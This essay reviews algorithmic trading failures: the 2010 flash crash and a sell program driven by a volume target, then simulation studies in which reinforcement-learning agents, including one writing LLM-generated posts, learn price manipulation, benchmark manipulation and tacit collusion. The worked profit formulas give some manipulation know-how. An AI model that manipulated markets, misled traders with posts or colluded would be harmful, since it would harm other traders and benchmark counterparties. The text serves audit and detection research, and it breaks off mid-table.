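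Depth is a more direct measure of demand. It is the number of contracts that the waiting buy orders in the order book would take. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC adviser, described how depth in the E-mini market shrank during the day:

| Time | Depth of buy orders (contracts) |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 |
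| 2:40 | 15,000 |
| About 2:45 | About 1,000 |

Traders could not easily see this happening because the exchange showed the public only ten price levels on each side of the last trade, and the orders closest to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon. The spread also stayed narrow while prices fell. Waddell & Reed defended itself by pointing out that the spread had widened for less than a second during its trade, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Berman instead concluded that volume and spreads are not always good indicators of liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price.

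### How the selling sped up

Fast trading firms and market makers bought many of the first contracts. These firms keep their inventories small, so they soon resold them, often to each other. The joint findings call this a "hot potato" effect. In 14 seconds shortly before 2:45:28, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This re-trading counted as volume, so the program sold more.

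Suppose investors who want to keep the contracts they buy will take up to 1,000 a minute, while re-trading doubles the market's volume each minute.

| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells | Investors buy | Total left with short-term traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 7,200 | 1,000 | 9,600 |

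In this example, the program's sales double every minute, but investors want no more contracts than before. By the fourth minute, short-term traders would have to hold 9,600 contracts. On the day of the crash, fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. In a case like this, the price therefore has to fall until somebody else is willing to buy.

Traders can also pass the risk between markets. In Lehalle's simplified model of the crash, market makers who buy the futures protect themselves by selling shares. Other market makers buy many of those shares and protect themselves by selling futures, which adds to the futures volume again.

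Whether this loop fades or grows depends on how much trading each contract sets off. Suppose every contract the program sells leads to R contracts of trading within a minute, including the original sale. The program sells an extra 0.09 × R contracts in the next minute. If R is 5, that is 0.45 of a contract, and the effect dies out. If R is above about 11, each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one more, and the selling accelerates even if everyone else trades as before. With a 20% target, R only has to pass 5. R's value on 6 May is unclear, because other traders' fears also raised the volume.

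*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) describes a similar loop in a mathematical model, in which some traders buy or sell faster and faster only because they have already started to speed up. Crashes in the model can occur at high or low volume, which is another reason not to treat volume as a sign of safety.

### The five-second pause

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini's price had dropped by more than 5% in about five minutes. Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. It acts when a chain of triggered orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place until an auction reopened the market.

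Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. By 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the drop. CME Group (2010), the company that runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to enter orders. This is plausible, especially because the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in the first six minutes or so of the recovery, more than twice as fast as during the fall. The market could apparently absorb heavy selling once buyers had returned. But we can't tell from a single event whether the pause brought them back, since very low prices might have done so anyway.

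The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms told the SEC's investigators that they had pulled back from trading because prices were moving too fast, they were hitting their own risk limits, and they suspected errors in their data. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

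### Disagreement over the cause

CME Group objected to blaming the order for the crash. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, the program sold more than half of them while the market was rising, and it made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME had its market's reputation to protect, but nobody seriously disputes these figures.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If volume doubles every minute, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume makes only 4.5% of the current minute's sales, even though its own sales are doubling too. The day's total volume is also a poor comparison because it includes a lot of re-trading. Kirilenko and colleagues separated the accounts that ended the day with a substantial net purchase or sale. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold about 34,000 more contracts than the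 buyers bought, a gap about as large as the program's 35,000 contracts.

On the program's selling during the rally, Berman argued that the order affected prices by changing how other traders behaved, and that this took several minutes. CME Group's strongest point is probably that traders were nervous about events in Europe before the order began. Buy-side depth had already fallen by about half, so a slower sale might not have prevented a crash.

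To test the common claim that fast traders were to blame instead, Kirilenko and colleagues took the 16 most active accounts that normally kept small inventories and measured how their holdings changed with the price from second to second. This relationship did not change significantly while prices were falling, but it did among slower market makers. The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, concluded that their inventories were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

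Fast traders still made the crash worse. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price was dropping sharply, and their repeated buying and selling raised the volume that the selling program was following. The study isn't fully independent of the joint findings, because its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official account of the futures market drew partly on an early version of their paper.

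Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage, which is buying in one market and selling in another to profit from a price difference. Arbitrage normally lets a seller of futures also benefit from buyers in the share market. When it stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market alone, which they found can be extremely costly for a large seller.

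In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing in the E-mini market. According to CAIA, an association for investment professionals, the CFTC alleged that he had modified an ordinary trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices. Prosecutors put his profit on the day of the crash at about $850,000. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. Eric Aldrich, an economist at UC Santa Cruz who had studied the trading data with colleagues, thought the spoofing allegations were "100 percent correct" but did not believe that Sarao had caused the crash (UC Santa Cruz, 2016).

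CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash and adding that regulators had reached the same conclusion. Its statement is hard to reconcile with the joint investigation, which found that liquidity failed in the E-mini before it failed in shares.

The objective was faulty whichever explanation of the crash is right. Even if Sarao or frightened investors had caused the whole fall, the program would have kept selling at any price, because its target didn't include a price. Re-trading would still have made it sell faster. Under that target, market volume also determined whether a $4.1 billion sale took 20 minutes or more than two hours, although the difference mattered a great deal to the seller.

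### Rewriting the target

A better target for the same order might be:

*Sell up to 75,000 contracts at 9% of the previous minute's volume, excluding rapid re-trading. Sell no more than 750 in any minute. Stop while the price is more than 2% below its starting level. Report any unsold contracts at 4:12.*

The price limit would have stopped the program during the plunge and let it continue once prices recovered. But if prices don't recover, the limit can leave the fund partly unhedged. If half the order is still unsold and the index falls another 5%, the fund loses about $100 million on shares that the unsold contracts would have protected. A looser limit makes such a loss less likely but allows more selling into a falling market.

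The limit of 750 contracts a minute makes the order take at least 100 minutes. By the time of the pause, the program could have sold only about 10,000 contracts instead of 35,000. The slower sale leaves the fund exposed to price changes for longer. If the index typically moves 2% in a day, spreading the sale evenly over 100 minutes instead of 20 raises the standard deviation of its cost from about $11 million to $24 million. The limit is probably the most dependable of the changes, because it works without anyone knowing why volume has risen.

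Excluding re-trading is harder because the exchange doesn't reveal who makes each trade, so a seller can't tell directly which contracts are being re-traded. In the invented example, excluding it would have kept sales at 900 a minute, within what investors wanted to buy. A rough substitute is to count no more than the usual volume for that time of day. If that is 5,900 contracts a minute, the program sells at most about 530, even when there are plenty of real buyers in a busy market. At that rate, it would still have had about 20,000 contracts to sell when trading stopped at 4:15, leaving $1.1 billion of shares without the protection the fund wanted. The program could use depth to recognise real demand and sell faster, but spoofers can fake depth.

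## Market manipulation learned from a profit reward

The selling program of May 2010 moved the price at its owner's expense. A program rewarded for profit can also learn to make money by moving the price, even if its developers never considered that strategy. Requiring the program to close its positions removes the false gains on unsold shares described earlier, but it doesn't prevent most of the strategies below, because they end with real profits and no shares left to sell.

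### From finding price differences to causing them

In the talk *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016), Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, described four levels of behaviour for a program that makes money from arbitrage. At the first level, the program passively searches for price differences, such as a share that costs $100.00 on one exchange and $100.03 on another. At the second, it sets off market movements to enlarge these opportunities, for instance by spoofing. At the third, it creates new opportunities, perhaps by introducing a financial instrument or deliberately splitting up a market. At the fourth, it maliciously subverts markets.

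Wellman illustrated the second level with Michael Coscia's futures trading, using data from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Coscia's program offered to buy 17 contracts at 115.86, then placed orders to sell 261 contracts at slightly higher prices. Within a quarter of a second, other traders sold it the 17 contracts, and it cancelled the large orders about 30 milliseconds later. It then did the reverse, placing orders to buy 309 contracts and selling its 17 at 115.88. The whole cycle took 0.61 seconds.

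A person designed that pattern. A learning program doesn't need any intent to manipulate, even at the higher levels, which seem to require progressively worse intentions. A profit reward gives the same score for $300 earned from an existing price difference and $300 earned from one the program caused. Whether the program learns to manipulate depends on whether it has actions that move prices and tries them often enough for its training to pick up the profit. In 2016 Wellman listed as an open question whether programs could learn manipulation automatically. Researchers have since tested this in simulated markets.

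### How a round trip can profit from its own price impact

The clearest mechanism comes from Tsaknaki and colleagues, who studied a trader with no information about the future and no influence except through its own trades. In each period it trades v units, where v is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Two rules set the prices:

Market price after the trade = price before it + f(v) + a random change

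Price the trader pays or receives = price before it + κv

The first rule contains the permanent impact, f(v). The second contains the temporary impact, which in this model affects only the current trade and grows in proportion to its size. The permanent impact of a purchase is

f(v) = θ × v^δ

and a sale of the same size has the opposite effect. θ (theta) is the impact of trading one unit, and δ (delta) sets how fast the impact grows with size. If δ is 1, the impact is linear, so a trade twice as large moves the price twice as far. If δ is ½, the impact follows a square root, the pattern described earlier for large orders. Any δ between 0 and 1 makes the impact concave, meaning that it grows more slowly than the trade.

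The trader has to make a round trip, which means that it starts and ends with nothing, so its purchases and sales add up to zero. Its expected cash flow is then

E = −[ Σ f(vₜ) × (vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T) + κ × Σ vₜ² ]

where Σ means adding up over the periods. The random changes drop out because they average zero. The terms in round brackets are everything the trader has yet to trade. On a round trip that is its current holding with the sign reversed, because it must sell whatever it holds, so the formula also reads:

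Expected profit = Σ (permanent impact of each trade × units held after it) − κ × Σ (size of each trade)²

Each purchase raises the value of what the trader already holds, and each sale lowers the value of what it still has to sell. Buying and then selling is profitable only if the gain exceeds the loss by more than the temporary costs.

Suppose a unit is 10,000 shares, θ is 1 cent and κ is 0.55 cents. The trader buys one unit in each of four periods, then sells two units in each of two periods. The table gives the price of each trade in cents above the starting price:

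| Period | Trade | Price, linear impact | Price, square-root impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Buy 1 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 3 | Buy 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 4 | Buy 1 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 5 | Sell 2 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 6 | Sell 2 | 0.90 | 1.49 |
| Result | | −0.60 (a $60 loss) | +0.57 (a $57 profit) |

The two cases differ only in the price of the last sale. The sale in period 5 lowers the market price by 2 cents with linear impact but by only 1.41 cents with square-root impact, which gives the trader a better price for its last two units. In the formula, the gain from permanent impact is 6 with linear impact and 7.17 with square-root impact, and the temporary cost is 6.6 either way, so the trader profits only with square-root impact. In that case, the four small purchases raise the price by 4 cents and the two larger sales lower it by only 2.8, leaving it about 1.2 cents higher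 than it began.

The pattern of the trades matters as much as the impact. Here is the result for different ways of selling the same four units:

| Sales | Linear impact | Square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| One unit in each of four periods | −$40 | −$40 |
| Two units in each of two periods | −$60 | +$57 |
| Four units at once | −$100 | −$100 |

Selling one unit at a time reverses the price increase from the purchases step by step. Selling everything at once leaves no units to lose value from the sale's permanent impact, but the temporary cost is too high. With linear impact, the expected profit of any round trip is (θ/2 − κ) × Σ vₜ², so every round trip loses money on average if κ is more than half of θ, as it is here. This loss isn't guaranteed if the impact is concave.

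The profit also depends on trade size. If the trader doubled every trade, the gain from square-root impact would grow 2.8-fold but the temporary cost would grow fourfold, turning the $57 profit into a loss of about $610. Tsaknaki and colleagues proved that trades always lose money once they are large enough, so a learning program can't make unlimited money this way and has to find the right size as well as the right pattern.

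The example shows how the sign of the result can change, but it is far from a realistic trade. The trader buys and sells 80,000 shares in total, so paying half of a two-cent spread on each would cost $800, many times the profit. Impact is larger in thinly traded markets, but the spread usually is too. Even if less than 4% of the four-cent rise faded before the first sale, that would be enough to erase the profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite many studies that found concave impact, but these measured the immediate effect of individual trades. Their model requires the permanent effect to be concave, which is a stronger assumption.

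### Learning the strategy without knowing the formula

Even if such an opportunity exists, a program has to find it in noisy data. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways to do this in a simulated market with 21 trading periods. The first was a conventional model that started with the correct formula, estimated θ, κ and δ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and used those estimates to calculate the best round trip. The second was a reinforcement learning agent that was given only the time, its inventory and the current price, and trained on 500 simulated sessions.

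They then tested each strategy in 1,000 new sessions at three levels of volatility. As a benchmark, they included the best strategy that an optimiser could find when it knew the true numbers. The table shows average profits in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money:

| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Middle (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with true numbers | 23 | 25 | 48 |
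| Fitted model, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Fitted model, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 sessions | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At low volatility, the learning agent made a small but clearly positive profit, while the fitted model with 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much. At middle volatility, the agent did better than the fitted model, even though that model had ten times as much data. Tsaknaki and colleagues fitted and tested the model 100 times at this volatility, and only 5% of the results differed significantly from zero, about what chance would produce. At high volatility, no method made a profit distinguishable from luck.

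The large losses came from fitted models that were wrong about the market. For example, a model that underestimates the temporary impact makes ruinously expensive large trades look cheap. With equal amounts of data, the learning agent had the higher average at every level, partly because it didn't have to estimate each number separately.

High volatility makes the opportunity harder to detect but does not remove it. In the $57 example, suppose the price also moves randomly by 20 cents a period, as in the earlier execution example. The standard deviation of the result is then about $11,700, and a trader would need around 166,000 round trips before the average profit was two standard errors above zero. A person trading a single stock would need a lifetime to make that many. A program that made ten a day in each of 500 stocks would need 33 trading days. Wellman's talk listed the ability to copy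 a method across securities and exchanges as one of the things that make algorithms special, and that ability would make weak patterns like this one easier to find.

It is unclear which of the three volatility levels is most realistic. The highest is based on the volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018, scaled to the time a typical large order takes. But the simulation applies this figure to each of the 21 periods. Spread over the whole order, it would be about 0.0037 per period, much closer to the middle level. Tsaknaki and colleagues also set δ to 0.1, so a trade 100 times as large moves the price only about 1.6 times as far. If price impact grew with the square root of trade size, that trade would move the price ten times as far, and manipulation would be less profitable.

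There is also reason to doubt how much the agent discovered for itself. It learned to buy in the first 20 periods and sell everything in the last, but the round-trip rule required that final sale. The printed reward also counts money spent on shares as income. Tsaknaki and colleagues attribute the agent's buying first to this reward, and when they reversed the sign, the agent sold first. The agent seems to have learned mainly how much to trade, and it found a profitable size without being told how prices respond. By their formula, the best strategy that buys equal amounts for 20 periods and then sells everything should earn about 0.0005, which is what the agent earned at low and middle volatility. The best strategy overall sells over several periods and earns much more.

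### Markets where other traders follow

The model above leaves out other traders' reactions, which real manipulators often depend on. In a pump and dump, for example, a trader drives up the price of something they own and then sells to those who follow. Takanobu Mizuta studied this in 2020 with a genetic algorithm, which tests many strategies, keeps the most successful ones, and combines or changes them to make new ones. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm found a pump-and-dump pattern without being given one, in an artificial market that had been designed to include trend-following programs, which bought because the price was rising.

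*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) tested whether a bonus for manipulation had caused a similar result. Its agents traded in a market with built-in herding and learned to repeat a four-phase manipulation cycle. Their original reward included a bonus for each completed cycle, which could explain the behavior. When the researchers removed the bonus and rewarded only the final return, the agents still completed 6 to 11 cycles, compared with 8 to 10 before. Their average profit across 20 test runs was 51%, compared with 43% with the bonus. Even a small neural network with no memory of past periods learned the strategy.

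The paper concludes that the cycle is the optimal strategy for its market. Retraining can't establish this, because two training runs may reach the same suboptimal strategy. The title's claim that square-root impact is necessary can't apply to all markets, since Tsaknaki and colleagues found profitable manipulation with a much more concave impact. But the test without the bonus is useful evidence that an ordinary profit reward can be enough to produce manipulation.

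Other studies provide much weaker evidence on whether a program would discover manipulation on its own, because they build the manipulation in. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (2016) gave a learning program a list of honest and manipulative actions, and it learned under which conditions the manipulative ones were profitable. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) models retail investors and manipulation by directly rewarding agents for following price trends and trading often. Such experiments can still show how manipulation affects a market.

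### Losing money on trades to move a benchmark

A program can also make money from a price change without selling anything at the new price. Many contracts pay an amount that depends on a benchmark, a published number such as an interest rate or an average market price. Someone who holds enough of these contracts may gain from moving the benchmark even if the trades that move it lose money.

Suppose a contract pays according to the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP), and a million shares trade that day. A trader buys 50,000 of them at 10 cents per share too much, which costs an extra $5,000. Those trades are 5% of the volume, so they raise VWAP by half a cent. If nothing else changes, the trader needs a contract on a million shares to recover the $5,000. But if the purchases also raise the price of everyone else's trades by 1 cent, VWAP rises by 1.45 cents, and the trader breaks even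 with a contract on about 345,000 shares and profits from a larger one.

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) describes a simulated market in which ten ordinary traders and one manipulator buy and sell a single asset through an order book for 10,000 time steps. The asset's true value varies around 100,000. Each trader arrives about 50 times on average, each time cancelling any old order and placing a new one for one unit. The ordinary traders use a deliberately simple strategy, in which each estimates the asset's value from its own imperfect information and asks for a random profit of up to 1,000 on the trade.

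The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the session. The manipulator also held a 40-unit position that paid according to the benchmark, which was four times the maximum number of units of the asset that any trader could hold. The position gained value when the benchmark rose in some simulations and when the benchmark fell in others. The manipulator used the same basic strategy as the other traders, but it could shift the price of each order by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that helped its position.

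The researchers ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they examined, then looked for an equilibrium, in which no trader could do better by switching to another strategy on the list. They repeated this in three types of market, from one with small price shocks and poor information to one with large shocks and good information. In every case the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500, or 2.5% of the asset's average value.

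The manipulator's trading profit fell, but its gain on the benchmark more than made up for this. Ordinary traders also did better than they would have without the manipulation, because the manipulator overpaid when it bought or accepted too little when it sold. The losers were outside the market, on the other side of the benchmark contracts. This makes the behaviour harder to catch, because the people trading with the manipulator have no reason to complain.

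Shearer and colleagues wrote this manipulator's strategy by hand, so the 2019 experiment shows that such manipulation can be profitable but not that a program would learn it. A later version, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning and again reported a loss in the market and a larger gain on the benchmark. In both versions, the manipulator's objective included the benchmark position, so moving the benchmark was a direct way to score well.

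A firm could create this incentive by accident. It might reasonably reward a program for the total value of the firm's holdings, so that the program takes account of risks elsewhere. If those holdings include contracts that depend on a price the program can move, the program can also increase its reward by moving that price. Rewarding only the result of the program's own trades would have removed the incentive in this experiment, because manipulation made that result worse. But it would also prevent the program from detecting when a trade reduces the firm's overall risk.

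The simulated market's simplifications could bias the result in either direction. The ordinary traders didn't take a higher price as evidence of higher value, which limited how far the manipulator could influence them. But they also didn't look for distorted prices to trade against, which professional traders would do. Shearer and colleagues noted that their manipulator ignored the state of the market and that many real benchmarks use more complex calculations than VWAP. Still, people do manipulate benchmarks. According to the 2019 paper, US and UK regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates.

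### Moving prices with words

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a reinforcement learning agent affect the market through social-media posts as well as trades. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to trade and a number from −1 to 1 for its opinion of the stock. A language model turned that number into a post in the style of an opinionated analyst. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. Byrd did not instruct the agent to mislead anyone and gave it no information about what the opinion number did.

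Another program, the sentiment trader, read a random sample of posts about once a minute. It used a separate model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would soon follow the prevailing mood. Both programs traded in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders from five days for eight stocks and one fund. The posts stayed within the simulation.

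Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent's posts didn't reach the sentiment trader, and 180 in which they did. The agent's average profit per one-hour session was about $533 in the first set and $803 in the second, a rise of 50%. Its profit rose for seven of the nine securities, and the sentiment trader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to use its posts to influence the sentiment trader's decisions for its own benefit.

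The mechanism is plausible, but these numbers support it less well than the 50% figure suggests. Results varied widely between sessions. If the trials were independent, the $270 difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Both sets of trials used the same days, so a day-by-day comparison might give a clearer answer, but Byrd didn't report a significance test. The sentiment trader's loss also grew by only about $2.45 a session, from about $17.30 to $19.75, so at most a small part of the agent's extra $270 can have come directly from the trader it was supposedly misleading. The rest must have come from trades against the replayed orders, whose owners couldn't react, or from luck.

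The results also come from the same hour of data on which the agent had trained. In an earlier test without the sentiment trader, the agent made more than $500 on average in its training hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour. The sentiment trader followed posts by a fixed rule, regardless of how well that had worked. Byrd suggested replacing it with a trader that could learn to ignore a misleading feed.

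Even so, the experiment illustrates a choice that a developer might make without thinking of manipulation. They might connect a trading program to a language model to publish market commentary and leave the reward unchanged. The posts can then affect the profit, so training may shape them. Individual posts might not reveal this. Byrd's language model wrote confident nonsense in any case, including a post that accused other traders of a pump and dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that hadn't happened. A better sign is published opinions that change in step with the program's own position.

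### Evidence from live trading

None of these experiments shows a learning program manipulating a real market. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023), a talk on a simple model of the order book, comes closest to real data. The model gives conditions under which a learning algorithm would learn to spoof, and researchers can estimate these from market data. Cartea and co-authors found that conditions on Nasdaq were conducive to spoofing. This finding concerns the incentive in real markets, and noise, fees or competition from other traders might still prevent a program from learning to respond to it. Byrd's earlier *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) also studied how a trading agent might spoof unintentionally.

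Trading records alone will rarely show whether trading was manipulative. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* points out that hedging, index rebalancing and the duty to get clients a good price often produce the same patterns around a benchmark as manipulation does. Cornerstone provides expert witnesses in such disputes, some of them for the accused, but the problem is real. Like a manipulator, a firm that hedges a benchmark contract will trade more when the benchmark is set and will reverse direction if its position reverses.

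The cost of the trades is a better clue. A firm that only wants to hedge will normally choose the cheapest way to trade, while a manipulator may pay more than necessary to move the price. The Michigan manipulator, for example, shifted its orders by 2.5%. If a live program regularly chose expensive orders when cheaper ones were available, but only when its firm held contracts on the benchmark, hedging would be a poor explanation.

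For a strategy based on round trips, the firm could run an experiment. On randomly chosen days, the program would calculate its orders but not send them, and the firm would work out what they would have earned at the actual market prices. A program with good forecasts should still show a profit, perhaps a larger one because its orders no longer push the price against it, while a program that profits from its own price impact should show none. In the $57 example, the market price would never rise, so the simulated purchases and sales would on average take place at the starting price.

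The experiment needs a lot of data, for the same reason that the strategy is hard to learn. It would also need access to the program and its reward, so an outside researcher couldn't run it from public prices. To show that the program learned manipulation from the reward, the firm would also have to check that nobody had written the pattern into its code or training examples. Retraining the program with a different reward, such as one that left out the benchmark contracts, would be a more direct test. If the expensive orders disappeared, the reward would be the likely cause.

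Wellman proposed looking for trouble earlier, using public programs that search for profitable opportunities but never trade, to warn people about what private trading systems might be finding. A firm could do something similar before release by training a copy of its program in a simulator and searching for round trips that make money without any forecast. Finding one would show that the reward encourages manipulation wherever the market allows it, although the real market may not offer the same opportunity, because the simulator's price rule might be wrong.

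## Collusion and herding among many trading agents

Some side effects arise when several systems react to each other. In a hypothetical example from FMSB, two bond dealers' agents withdraw their offers at the same time. Tacit collusion occurs when rivals keep competition restrained without agreement or communication. Herding occurs when many traders take the same side at the same time because they react alike.

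### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Researchers have studied collusion between trading programs with versions of a model that the economist Albert Kyle, later a co-author of the flash crash study, published in 1985. A few informed traders learn what an asset is really worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, so it can't tell who is informed, and it moves the price in proportion to that total:

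Price change = impact per share × (informed orders + noise orders)

Profit = (true value − price) × shares bought

Suppose two programs have information that a share is worth 30 cents more than its current price, and each 1,000 shares bought raises the price by 1 cent. Noise traders' buy and sell orders cancel out on average.

| Orders | Price rise | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
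|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 10,000 | 20 cents | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both buy 7,500 | 15 cents | $1,125 | $1,125 |
| First buys 11,250, second buys 7,500 | 18.75 cents | $1,266 | $844 |

Buying 10,000 each is the competitive outcome, because neither program can earn more by changing only its own order. If the programs acted together as a cartel to maximise their joint profit, they would buy 7,500 each. But if one program buys only 7,500, the other can make an extra $141 by buying more than that.

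If the cheated program responds by going back to 10,000 shares, the best the cheater can do is the competitive $1,000, which is $125 less than it made when both held back. After two such periods it has lost more than it gained. So holding back can be the most profitable choice for each program, provided that its rival would respond this way. Each program only has to learn that large orders tend to come before bad results. It doesn't have to communicate with its rival or have a concept of collusion.

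The cartel harms everyone who relies on the price by making it less accurate. When the true value is 30 cents away, competing programs move the price 20 cents towards it, while the cartel moves it only 15. Liquidity also falls if the market maker adapts to the cartel's restraint. Each share that an informed trader orders then conveys more information, so in Kyle's model any order moves the price about 6% more.

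### Punishment at low noise, bad luck at high noise

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein summarises two 2025 working papers he wrote with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. They replaced the informed traders in a similar market with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of the estimated payoff from every action in every situation. After each trade, it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards the sum of the latest result and the estimated future payoff. It mostly picks the action with the highest entry, and tries others less often as training goes on.

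The programs earned more than the competitive profit when the market had little noise or a lot of it, but not in between. The researchers found that the extra profit had different causes at low and high noise.

At low noise, the programs learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They traded gently as long as the price stayed within a threshold, and aggressively once it moved past it. The strategy needs a quiet market because cheating has to show up in the price. In the example, cheating moves the price an extra 3.75 cents, which is obvious if noise orders typically move it by 1 cent but invisible if they move it by 20.

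When noise was high, the programs placed smaller orders by mistake. Suppose noise moves the price with a standard deviation of 20 cents. The profit on 11,250 shares then has a standard deviation of $2,250, compared with $1,500 for 7,500 shares. Suppose a program's table holds the correct average profit for each order, $1,266 for the larger and $1,125 for the smaller, and the program gives each new result a weight of 10%. A single result $1,406 below average lowers the larger order's entry below the smaller one's, and this happens more than a quarter of the time. The program then switches to the smaller order and, because it no longer places the larger one, gets no new results to correct the entry.

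Good luck with the larger order has no matching effect, because a program that overrates that order keeps placing it and the average soon comes back down. Bad luck with the smaller order can reverse the switch, but this is less likely because the smaller order's results vary less. Over time the programs therefore abandon too many aggressive trades, a mistake the researchers call over-pruning. Goldstein labels the low-noise result "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise one "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

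### Pushing a price up together

The second paper gave the programs some ability to plan by adding structure that helps them anticipate events. Its market also included momentum traders, who follow price trends. When the asset's true value rose, the planning programs bought until the price overshot that value, then sold as the price came back down. They profited at the expense of the momentum traders. The simpler Q-learning programs did not behave this way.

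The experiments on manipulation showed that a single program can learn a pump and dump, but doing it with rivals is harder. Whoever sells first gets the best price, so each program has a reason to sell early and spoil the scheme for the rest. Goldstein describes the mechanism that keeps the programs cooperating as similar to the price trigger, though more complex. A joint pump and dump makes prices overshoot, whereas holding back makes them slow to reflect news, so Goldstein thinks regulators responsible for stability may find the pump and dump more worrying. The result depends on the momentum traders, who keep following the price however often they lose.

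### Forcing one agent to cheat

High profits don't show whether the programs are enforcing restraint or have just learned to trade too little. To tell which, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, including its agents, their histories and all the random draws still to come. In the copy, they forced one agent to deviate for a single period, for example by placing the most profitable order for that period. They then ran both versions and compared the rival's behaviour. Since the versions started out the same, a difference in the rival's behaviour is almost certainly a response to the deviation.

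Restraint counts as enforced if deviating loses money overall and the rival responds more aggressively than a trader maximizing only current-period profit would. The comparison with such a trader matters in price-setting games, where even a firm that isn't trying to punish a rival will partly match its price cut.

Tran and Yu added three checks. They tested agents known to punish, to make sure the method would detect them. They also tested agents that could not be colluding, such as a trader with no rivals or one trained to care only about the current period. Finally, they changed the scale of the market to expose fixed habits. If a market becomes twice as deep, so that 2,000 shares move the price by 1 cent, the competitive order in the example doubles to 20,000 shares and the cartel's to 15,000. An agent that always buys 14,000 shares would look very competitive in the original market and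 more restrained than a cartel in the deeper one, although its behaviour never changed.

In the main trading result, Q-learning agents scored 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is a cartel, equivalent to orders of 7,850 shares in the example. But when one agent was forced to deviate, its rivals never reacted, and the deviation added 23% of one period's competitive profit. Agents trained to ignore the future scored 1.24, so they traded even less than a cartel would, and the threat of punishment can't have restrained them. Tran and Yu traced the restraint to over-pruning. It disappeared when they also updated the agents with what their other possible orders would have earned.

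This supports Dou, Goldstein and Ji's explanation for noisy markets more than it contradicts it. The two studies disagree mainly about markets with low noise, where rivals in Tran and Yu's market responded to the deviation by trading harder, but not enough to make it unprofitable. The earlier study's market differed in several ways, including having long-term investors who ignored information, so each result may be right for its own market. The audit tests a deviation that lasts only one period, so it could also miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating.

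Q-learning agents can punish a competitor for cutting prices. In a game where two firms set prices, they responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money. In another market, the same learning method produced a mistake rather than this kind of enforcement.

### What language models learned from their rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models. In trading, copies of one model learned to place orders exactly equal to the value shown in their instructions. In a deep market, these orders earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, which is about what a cartel would earn. But the model made the same trades when it had no rival.

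For a clearer comparison, Tran and Yu used the price-setting game to train the same model against three kinds of rival: copies of itself, a tit-for-tat program that repeated the model's last price, and a cheater that undercut the monopoly price about half the time. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%.

| Rival in training | Profit, competitive level = 1 | Response to the cut | Effect of the cut on profit |
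|---|---|---|---|
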